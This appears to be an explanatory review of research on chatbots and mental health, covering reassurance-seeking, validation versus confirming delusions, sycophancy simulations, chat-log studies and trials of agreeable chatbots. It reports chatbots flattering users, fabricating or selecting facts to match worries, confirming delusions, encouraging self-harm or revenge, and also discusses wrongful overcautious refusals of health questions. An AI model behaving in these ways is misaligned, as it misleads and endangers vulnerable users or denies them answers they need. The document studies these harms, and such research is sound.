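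Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis, looked at the replies instead of the users. Wang turned 360 Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance into messages for four models, then used one of those models, GPT-5.4, to score the replies:

| Behaviour in the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
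| Invited further discussion | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Pointed out the reassurance-seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

One GPT-5.4 reply mixed these behaviours. A 21-year-old terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease could not cause it. The model gave that reassurance, explained that reassurance tends to wear off in health anxiety, and suggested slow breathing. Then it offered to go through the person's symptoms and help decide whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS, an offer an anxious person could easily take up repeatedly.

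The scores probably overstate the problem. The judge marked that reply as too certain, but thinking about a disease can't give anyone ALS. Wang checked the selection of posts against three human annotators but used only the model to score the replies. Each test also stopped after one answer, which would have been enough for many people.

### Reasons for doubt

Some evidence suggests that dependence on AI does not worsen distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. We would expect this result if distressed people simply use chatbots more.

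In a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, anxiety fell slightly among people assigned to ChatGPT, but the change was not statistically significant. *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold* (Grosshans, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes an anxious patient who first tried to treat herself with a chatbot, and suggests that such use may make it easier to seek ordinary care.

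These results make it unlikely that chatbots quickly make most anxious people much worse. They are less informative about people who already seek reassurance compulsively, because an average across all users could hide harm to that group, and because dependence on AI is broader than repeatedly seeking reassurance about the same fear.

Testing the chatbots directly could also miss a slow cycle. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a script in which a language model plays a person with OCD who repeatedly asks for reassurance, to test whether the chatbot keeps giving it. Conversations in this audit lasted at most ten turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. That is long enough to catch a chatbot that gives the same answer nine times in a row, but not to catch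 what happened to Daniel, who never asked more than nine questions in a day. If he opened a new chat each time and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones, it would have no record that he had asked before. The simulated user also has no anxiety that can fade and return, because it is only following instructions to act anxious.

A better test would raise the same fear in separate chats over several weeks, with the chatbot's memory on for some and off for others. That could show whether a chatbot detects the pattern. Researchers would still have to follow real people to find out whether the pattern harms anyone.

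### What to say instead

Therapists have traditionally told patients to stop seeking reassurance and relatives to stop giving it. *Reassuringly calm* warns that this advice can do harm, because reassurance may be the only source of relief for someone without treatment. The people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed became more frightened when nobody would reassure them, and some with OCD also felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or found someone else to ask.

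Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping patients to seek support instead of reassurance. Reassurance is about the danger ("Is it a tumour?"), while support is about coping with the fear ("This is a bad evening, can you sit with me?"). The change may be hardest for people with health anxiety. Seven of the ten in their study could not recall ever seeking support for it, even after the interviewer gave examples.

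In an experiment reported in *How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019), participants did a kitchen task designed to make them worry about safety, then asked a partner for reassurance. Half the partners withheld it, and the other half encouraged the participant to cope instead of answering. Participants rated the encouraging response as much more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. Those who received it also asked for reassurance somewhat less (0.33 standard deviations), but that difference could have been due to chance. Declining kindly at least did not seem to lead to more requests for reassurance.

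The Centre for Clinical Interventions' *Responding to Reassurance-Seeking*, an Australian guide for carers, recommends a caring tone and a consistent message. Carers can remind the person that the anxiety will pass and that certain strategies have worked before, but should let the person take the lead. Karr encourages clients to delay asking for reassurance, by five minutes at first and then gradually longer, and to respond to the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not."

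A chatbot could combine these ideas when Daniel asks about his headache for the sixth time on Friday:

"You've been worrying about this all day, and that sounds exhausting. We've talked about the same headache five times, and each answer seems to help only for a little while, so I don't think a sixth would do you much good. Could you leave your phone in another room for ten minutes and see whether the worry changes? If the headache changes or you have a new symptom, though, you should get medical advice."

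The reply validates Daniel's feeling without endorsing his fear, and it explains why the chatbot won't answer again. It doesn't list the warning signs of a tumour, because he would probably start checking himself for them. Leaving them out is reasonable only if an earlier answer covered them.

Users can also give a chatbot standing instructions to decline repeated questions. Zaboski and colleagues caution that current models follow such instructions imperfectly and that a distressed person can open a new session. Some patients might even start compulsively checking that the block still works.

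### Refusing the wrong person

A chatbot that is too quick to treat repeated questions as a compulsion will turn away people who need an answer. For example, a father who asks twice about the dose of his daughter's medicine may have misread the label the first time. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious replies to health questions are themselves unethical and dangerous.

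Because most people don't have OCD, even a fairly accurate detector would flag many people by mistake. Barkhuff cites a lifetime prevalence of 2.3 per cent in the United States. Suppose a chatbot checks 1,000 users, 23 of whom have OCD and are compulsively seeking reassurance. If it recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would flag about 21 people correctly and 49 by mistake. The share with OCD would be much higher among people who ask the same thing many times, which is a good reason to wait for a long run of repeated questions before declining to answer.

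Wrongly refusing to answer can also do more harm than answering unnecessarily. One more answer adds only a little to the reassurance a person with OCD has already had many times, while one wrong refusal could result in a child getting the wrong dose. So a chatbot should answer the first question fully, answer again if the person may have misunderstood, and treat any new symptom or fact as a new question.

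## When does validating a feeling become confirming a false belief?

Validating a feeling becomes confirming a false belief when a reply goes beyond how a person feels and accepts what they say is happening. If a man says his neighbours are poisoning his water, "You must be terrified" is true whether or not the water is poisoned. "Have you tried bottled water?" takes the poison for granted, even though it sounds neutral and practical. Experiments support the first kind of reply. There is growing evidence that the second kind can strengthen a false belief, though nobody has shown how often chatbots do this to people who would otherwise have stayed well.

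### Six levels of validation

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a central part of dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed for people who are chronically suicidal. In 1997 she described six levels of validation.

Suppose Maria's colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the office kitchen, and she believes they are plotting to have her sacked. At her last job, colleagues bullied her until she left.

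| Level | What the listener does | What the listener might say to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | "Tell me what happened in the kitchen." |
| 2 | Reflects back accurately | "They went quiet, and you took it to mean they're plotting." |
| 3 | Puts an unspoken feeling into words | "I wonder if it was humiliating, too." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by the person's past or biology | "After your last job, a silence like that would alarm you." |
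| 5 | Finds the reaction reasonable in the present situation | "Most people feel uneasy when a room goes quiet." |
| 6 | Treats the person as an equal who can cope with honesty | "I'm not convinced they're plotting, and I'd rather tell you so." |

Listeners can most easily slip into endorsing a false belief at level five. At level four, they explain Maria's alarm by her past, which can be honest even if there is no plot. Calling her reaction reasonable now, as they do at level five, requires knowing something about the present situation. They can fairly say "most people would feel uneasy", but the similar statement "most people would realise they were plotting" endorses her belief.

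Linehan's rule is to validate only what is valid. Maria's unease is valid, and so is her wish to keep her job. But the plot is a guess. If she planned to send the whole office an accusing email, a good therapist would try to talk her out of it. The National Academy of Medicine advises caution about emotional validation and mirroring by chatbots, because these responses can reinforce existing patterns without challenging harmful thoughts. In Linehan's terms, such a chatbot offers the lower levels of validation but not the sixth, which involves honesty.

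Experiments suggest that dismissing people's feelings makes them feel worse. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) gave students stressful mental arithmetic and randomly assigned them to an experimenter who validated or dismissed their feelings about it. The students whose feelings were dismissed felt worse, their hearts beat faster and they sweated more. Steven Linton and colleagues (2012) found that people taking a painful test were in a better mood when the experimenter validated them. Greville-Harris and colleagues (2016) also linked invalidating feedback to the kinds of reactions people have to a threat.

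The experiments tested healthy volunteers under mild, brief stress. Nobody disputed that the arithmetic was hard, so validating a student's frustration did not risk confirming a false belief. The experiments are a good reason to acknowledge Maria's fear, but not to agree with her about the plot.

### How clinicians answer a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. The patient may come up with new reasons for the belief or stop confiding in the doctor. Agreeing is no better, because a psychiatrist who has agreed that a patient's water is poisoned will find it hard to explain later why she is prescribing medication.

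In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist asks about the belief with curiosity, without accepting it. She might ask the man when he first suspected his neighbours and how sure he is now. If he says 90 per cent, she can ask about his remaining doubt. They look for other explanations for the taste of the water and may agree on a way to test one. She also responds to his fear and checks that he is drinking enough.

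Eventually he will probably ask, "Do you believe me?" The psychologist Xavier Amador, whose brother had schizophrenia, advises hearing the person out before answering. He then suggests giving an honest opinion, apologising if it hurts, admitting that it could be wrong and proposing to agree to disagree. A chatbot could say, "I can hear how frightened you are. I don't think your neighbours are poisoning the water, though I could be mistaken. When did you last have something to drink?"

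Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions to either befriending, which offered warm conversation about everyday things, or a therapy called Feeling Safe, in which patients tested whether they were safer than they feared. Conviction in the delusion fell by about 11 points more with Feeling Safe than with befriending, on a scale of 0 to 100. Kind company therefore seems to help more when it includes helping the patient examine the belief.

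The evidence for this approach in general is weaker. In a meta-analysis by Sameer Jauhar and colleagues (2014), cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by only 0.25 standard deviations, and by close to zero in studies where the assessors did not know who had received it. Most patients also take medication, so even a chatbot that copied a therapist's manner perfectly would provide only a small part of the treatment.

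### Ten agreeing replies

A person who reasons carefully can still end up sure of something false if the evidence that reaches them is slanted. This is easiest to calculate in odds. A belief held at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength:

strength = chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has discovered a new law of physics. She assumes that a chatbot would call a real discovery brilliant 90 per cent of the time and a mistaken one brilliant 45 per cent of the time. Each "brilliant" then has a strength of 2, and ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

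odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1,024 ≈ 10.3

probability = 10.3 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 91%

After five such replies she would be at 24 per cent, and after seven she would think the discovery more likely real than not.

If the chatbot would call any theory brilliant 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the theory is true, its praise is no evidence for hers. Each reply then has a strength of 1, and ten of them should leave her at 1 per cent. She did the arithmetic correctly but started from a wrong assumption about the chatbot.

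She could also mistakenly count the same evidence ten times. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so a chatbot that began with "brilliant" will tend to repeat that judgement. If the last nine replies only repeat the first, she has one piece of evidence, and her belief should rise to about 2 per cent.

### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

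Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. ("Bayesian" refers to the method of updating beliefs used above.) They wanted to explain cases such as that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off his family.

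The simulated user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and the stronger her belief, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then receives two news items and tells her about one. Each item has a three in five chance of pointing towards the truth, so it favours the answer it points to by 1.5 to 1. To become 99 per cent sure of either answer, she needs to hear 12 more items for it than against it.

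An impartial chatbot picks a piece of information at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. With an impartial chatbot, users hardly ever became 99 per cent sure that vaccines were dangerous. They did so significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of this false belief, because the outcome depended entirely on which opinion they happened to voice first.

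A chatbot that made things up at random misled fewer users than one that made up what they wanted to hear, so fabrication explains only part of the effect. Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false helped but didn't solve the problem, because true information can still mislead when it is selected to match a user's worry. An impartial chatbot passes on a worrying item about vaccines 40 per cent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one, choosing between two items for a worried user, passes on a worrying item if either of them is worrying, which happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²).

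### Why knowing about flattery isn't enough

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. Far fewer of them ended up with false beliefs. Those talking to a very sycophantic chatbot soon noticed and stopped trusting it. Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous because many of the replies were informative and users couldn't tell which, so ignoring them all would have meant losing good evidence. Informed users were also worse at detecting sycophancy in a chatbot that selected true facts than in one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary information.

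The remaining risk is small, though. Because the informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, probability theory limits how often she can be badly misled. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. The uninformed user has no such protection because, although she calculates correctly, she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

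Real users know much less about how chatbots work. Chandra and colleagues point out that Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but carried on anyway, as did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A user who has been told that chatbots flatter people may still not know how much to discount a particular compliment.

The model also simplifies the user's life. She hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, so no friend can correct her. She never loses sleep and doesn't care which answer is right. She starts with 50 per cent confidence in the false belief, whereas most people would start out thinking it very unlikely that they live in a false universe. Starting closer to the truth makes false certainty rarer in the simulation, although sycophancy still makes it more likely. The model therefore shows how agreement alone could produce false certainty,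 but not how often this happens to real people.

### What people report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often the belief that an AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. More than half of all the reports described isolation, and four described a suicide.

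Everyone who filled in the form already suspected a chatbot had played a part, and nobody checked the accounts or the diagnoses. Pairs of clinicians agreed only moderately about who was deluded. The figure of 50 in 102 could also be too low. The form for relatives asked whether the person thought the AI was alive, but not whether the chatbot had agreed with the person, so some relatives may not have mentioned that it had.

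Health records avoid some of this bias because they include patients who had no complaint about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened a mental illness, most often by reinforcing delusions. The researchers also found 32 who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

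Thirty-eight in 54,000 is fewer than one in 1,000, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and mentioned them in only 126 patients' notes. Aarhus University says the number of such notes rose over time, partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. The researchers say the study doesn't prove causation, and nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

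A larger American search had a similar result. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that psychosis linked to AI was rare among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of the cases, 61 per cent involved people in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). People in a first episode may be unusually easy to influence because a belief is still forming, but this is also when they are most likely to be getting worse for other reasons.

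### What the chatbots said

Reports and medical notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the complete text of 4,761 conversations, containing 391,562 messages, from 19 users who had been harmed. A language model labelled every message, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and in 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were of great importance.

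The paper's best-known finding is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages, though the paper also gives the figure as more than 80 per cent. But the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it simply summarised what the user had said, as more than a third of the chatbots' messages did. Summarising is Linehan's second level of validation. Any good listener does it, and it is much easier to defend than telling someone that their insight is worth billions.

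In the logs, chatbots also sometimes acknowledged the feelings of users in crisis without endorsing self-harm or violence. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their pain, and they encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 per cent of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings about 60 per cent of the time but encouraged the violence in a third of cases. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot could have recognised his grief and rage without discussing revenge, but it suggested that he try to bring her back first and then take revenge if he still wanted to. These percentages are rough because they come from only 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages.

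Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and they left out logs that showed no delusions, so flattery might have been just as common in ordinary conversations with the same chatbots. Most of the messages they could trace to a specific model came from GPT-4o.

### Who influences whom?

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same set of messages to study whether users were leading the chatbots or the chatbots were leading users. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tested whether earlier messages predicted later ones. A model in which chatbots and users influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots merely echoed users.

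The table gives their estimates of accumulated influence as odds. It also shows how many messages the affected party sent before the influence of one message fell by half.

| Influence | Typical increase in the odds of a delusional message | Messages until half had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 times | 0.8 |
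| User on chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A delusional message from a user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but more than three quarters of that effect was gone one reply later. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies lasted longer and did the most to keep delusions going. As with the ten "brilliant" replies, a chatbot that sticks to its first opinion can seem to have confirmed that opinion many times. Making chatbots less agreeable may therefore not be enough if they can't take back something they said earlier.

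The time order makes influence more plausible but doesn't prove it. A user becoming manic over one long night could make both sides of the conversation steadily stranger. And because a chatbot is built to predict text, it might say what the user was already about to say. Mehta and colleagues accept that such hidden causes remain possible. They could not ethically run an experiment that deliberately encouraged people's delusions.

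The logs and the 185 reports shouldn't count as wholly separate evidence, because both drew on the Human Line Project and some people may be in both. They describe what severe cases look like, but they came from people who already saw themselves or a relative as harmed.

### One conversation, five chatbots

Researchers can test chatbots without putting anyone at risk. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a long conversation between an older version of ChatGPT and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT went along with this belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers gave this history to five models as if it were their own conversation, then sent messages from Lee on topics such as stopping his medication, cutting off his family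 or hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist.

Each model saw the messages with no history, with 50 turns of it and with all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several qualities. Four of these, such as accepting the delusion as true or adding to it, made up a risk score:

| Model | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 |
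| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it assured him that "the glitches are real". It objected only narrowly, telling him to speak to his prescriber before stopping his medication but accepting the idea that the drugs were dulling his view of the simulation. Claude and GPT-5.2, by contrast, responded more safely when they had more history. The safer models often admitted that they had been wrong to go along with Lee earlier, and used the relationship to make it easier for him to accept help.

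The raters scored warmth separately and found GPT-4o, which usually confirmed the delusion, the least warm of the five models. The two safest models were both warmer. This is some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot can express care for a deluded person without confirming the delusion.

Lee was invented, so he had no real beliefs for a chatbot to change. The researchers also usually collected only one reply per message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study for testing only five models and for using a conversation that adapted to the chatbot's replies. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and newer models have replaced the others. Some later tests, such as *DelusionEval* (2026), use conversations from real users.

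### Did the illness come first?

People who are becoming psychotic or manic may talk to chatbots more because they are ill. Mania makes people talkative, sleepless and full of grand ideas, and a chatbot is available when most other people are asleep. Someone who is afraid of their neighbours may also prefer confiding in a chatbot to confiding in anyone nearby. Heavy chatbot use would then be an early symptom, and the belief that an AI is conscious would only be a newer form of older delusions about radio and television.

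Some cases fit this explanation well. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had already begun treatment for psychosis when he started spending most evenings with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, but it could have made the illness harder to treat.

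*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania followed drug use. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict his doctors. The drugs are enough to explain how the episode began, but a patient whose chatbot contradicts medical advice may well stay ill for longer.

Other evidence is harder to explain by illness alone. In the 185 reports, only about a third of the people had a known psychiatric diagnosis beforehand, and 6 per cent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. But the relatives may not have known about earlier problems, and many people have no diagnosis until their first episode. Morrin and colleagues also found that most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, shortly after the flattering GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory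 across chats. That timing fits a chatbot effect, but fewer than half of the reports gave a date, and the group began collecting them in August 2025, when harms from that spring and summer would have been easiest to remember.

Both explanations could easily be true of the same person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and made-up facts. A man who hasn't slept for three days might turn to a chatbot because he is becoming manic, then become surer of his mission because the chatbot agrees with him. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not yet established cause. Some chatbots have probably worsened delusions that were already forming, but the evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise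 have stayed well is much weaker.

### Chatbots can also correct false beliefs

In less than an hour, a chatbot can weaken a belief that people have held for years. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a short conversation with GPT-4, which either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Among those whose theory GPT-4 challenged, belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

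In a later set of experiments, Costello and other colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. It was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and people rated the version that argued for the theory more favourably. Unlike the chat logs, these experiments provide causal evidence, but the chatbot was following instructions to persuade rather than drifting into agreement. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, which is more encouraging than Chandra and colleagues' simulation might suggest.

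A chatbot might do less harm if it adjusted its replies when a user showed signs of delusion. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), this adjustment substantially reduced the build-up of delusional language in conversations with simulated users, but whether it would help real people is unknown.

Delusions are also harder to correct than conspiracy theories. A person who doubts the moon landings can look at the same photographs as everyone else, but there are no published facts about whether one man's neighbours are poisoning his water. If a chatbot argued that they probably weren't, he might take it as one more contradiction. It could still ask whether he had drunk anything today and whether someone he trusted could come round.

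## Are people better or worse off after using supportive chatbots?

On average, people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot for three or four weeks end up neither much better nor much worse off. Randomised trials have found little effect on their mood, though some found slight harm to their social lives. Several chatbots designed to improve mental health have helped the people who used them. But a chatbot that agrees with people can do harm much faster, since after one conversation with a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel, people are surer they were right and less willing to apologise than after one with a chatbot that disapproves.

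### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The best-known evidence on agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026), which first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases. For a separate set of messages describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the rate was 47 per cent.

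The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, is easy to misread. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests that the figure is a gap in percentage points. For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the reported difference is 48, so the AI rate would be about 87 per cent. If the difference were a relative increase, the rate would be 58 per cent. The rates for ordinary advice leave out replies that took no side. The typical model's rate is based on 885 replies to about 3,000 questions, so most of its answers probably neither endorsed nor criticised the user.

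Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a reply or chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows how participants who received endorsement differed from those who received disapproval.

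| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. In real disputes, willingness to make amends differed by half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after agreement.

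Participants nevertheless rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Researchers found the same gap between satisfaction and benefit in debriefing after trauma.

In this experiment, a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Endorsement caused the harm, whether the tone was friendly or flat. But an experiment with a single written reply can't show what warmth does over months, when a user may come to trust a friendly chatbot more than a dull one.

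It is also unclear how many of the people in the live chats were worse off. Nobody checked who was at fault in those disputes, so someone who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The research measured people's intentions on the day of the chat and did not track whether anyone later lost a friend.

### Agreement or the absence of criticism?

The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so the difference could come from agreement making people more certain, disapproval making them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but people tended to read neutral replies as implicit agreement.

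Steve Rathje and colleagues' preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, describes three experiments with 3,285 people, measuring their attitudes before and after they discussed political subjects such as gun control and abortion with a chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. Participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits. They tended to see the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

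The last of these experiments compared chatbots that supplied facts on the user's side with chatbots that only affirmed the user's view. The one-sided facts did most to make people more extreme and certain, while the affirmation did most to make the chat enjoyable. This fits the simulations in which a chatbot misled users with only selected true statements. A company could therefore remove the flattery users notice and still leave most of the effect on their beliefs in place.

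*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) created a neutral comparison by using a second model to remove affirming language from the replies. In a side study with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Some of the effect in the *Science* paper may therefore have come from disapproval in its comparison group, although the two papers measured different things.

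The researchers mainly wanted to know how a chatbot's agreement affects people's other relationships. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, then imagine raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who used the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

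Ibrahim and her colleagues next ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants had 12 conversations with an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no conversations. All three versions had the same instructions about tone. By the end, users of the agreeing version were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

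Those differences are small, and the study found none on several other measures. People in the agreeing group spent just as much time with others, felt just as well understood by them and were in no worse a mood. They also did not rate themselves further above average, which conflicts with Rathje's result. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday conversations would probably have had smaller effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helped fund the work.

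The lower satisfaction was more closely related to how small the gap had become between feeling understood by the chatbot and by other people. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not in itself seem to cause it. A man whose wife understands him very well may lose nothing by also having an agreeable chatbot, though the comparison is riskier for someone whose friends are kind but rather distracted.

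### A month of daily conversations

In early 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

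Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The finding that attracted the most attention was that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent. However, people were not randomly assigned how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people have more reason to keep chatting. Some of the authors worked at OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about the favourable results and perhaps a small reason to trust the unfavourable ones.

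*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of friendliness itself. Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford used activation steering to make a Llama model more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendliest versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the least friendly were formal and distant. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

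The friendly versions made people feel slightly better just after a chat, but using them for a month had no measurable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference from the distant versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out even a modest average benefit or harm under these conditions. Effects on loneliness and social connection were also indistinguishable from zero.

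Friendliness did increase attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who had talked to friendly versions were about 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI company in future. But people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that trained its model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much its users would enjoy the friendliness a month later.

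Twenty-three per cent of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which Kirk and her colleagues treat as a possible early sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version rather than a distant one, or for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional subjects. This is still a long way from a clinical problem, because the measure would include someone who simply missed a pleasant routine.

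The trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement, because steering the model from the coldest extreme to the warmest also raised its sycophancy from 37 to 89 per cent in the researchers' tests. If the friendly versions did agree too much, it is even more striking that a month of using them did not make the average participant feel worse.

The topic of the conversations mattered slightly more than their manner. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated British politics. Kirk and her colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Against that group, the emotional conversations made no difference and the political ones seemed to help, so the emotional conversations may simply have been a poor use of time. This second comparison is weaker evidence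 because people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

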